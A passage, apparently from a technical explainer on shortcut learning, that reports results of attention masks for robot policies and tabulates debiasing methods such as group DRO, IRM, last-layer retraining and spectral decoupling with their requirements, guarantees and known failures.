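| With attention masks | 103 of 150 | 80 of 150 |

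The masks doubled the number of successes in the changed scenes. In simulation, they also improved success in changed scenes for all four robot models on all eight tasks. But most of the distractions were new objects, so the tests do not show what would happen if a cue that predicted the right movement in training later predicted the wrong one.

The method requires people to annotate what is relevant, and Sun and colleagues expect it to fail when relevance is ambiguous or an important object is hidden. The attention loss also often conflicted with learning the movements. In one run, the training code removed the conflicting part of the attention loss's gradient in 11,152 of 20,000 steps.

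### The methods compared

| Method | What it changes | What it needs | What it can guarantee | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersion penalty | Attention weights | A penalty strength | A limit on one channel's effect, if values are bounded, nothing bypasses attention and the weights stay dispersed | Larger value vectors restore the reliance |
| Channel dropout | Inputs during training | Knowledge of which inputs fail together | In a linear model with squared error, an exact penalty on squared contributions | A channel that is present but misleading |
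| Group reweighting | Weights of training examples | Group labels | A shortcut independent of the label in the weighted data | Memorised or unrepresentative minority examples |
| Group DRO | Weights of group losses | Group labels | At its optimum, the lowest possible worst-group loss on the training data | Memorised minority examples |
| Last-layer retraining | Final linear layer | A small balanced data set | A shortcut independent of the label in the retraining data | Features that omit the core feature or mix it with the shortcut |
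| Counterfactual data | Training examples | A way to edit the shortcut and check the label | An independent shortcut, if the edits balance it and change nothing else | Edits that alter the core feature |
| Invariance (IRM) | Training loss | Environments in which the shortcut varies | No general guarantee; isolates the core channel in the two-channel example | A shortcut that is equally predictive in every environment |
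| Gradient penalty | Sensitivity to the shortcut | The shortcut's channel or direction | At zero penalty, no first-order response at the training points | An output that changes only between those points |
| SITAR | Noise on latent dimensions | Separated features and a more strongly correlated shortcut | For small noise, a penalty weighted by squared correlation | A core feature concentrated in one dimension |
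| Spectral decoupling | Size of the outputs | A core feature that explains the shortcut's exceptions | In the two-channel model, no use of the shortcut if the core channel is perfect | A noisy core feature |
| Attention masks | Target for attention | Annotations of relevant regions | No limit on reliance | Ambiguous or hidden objects |
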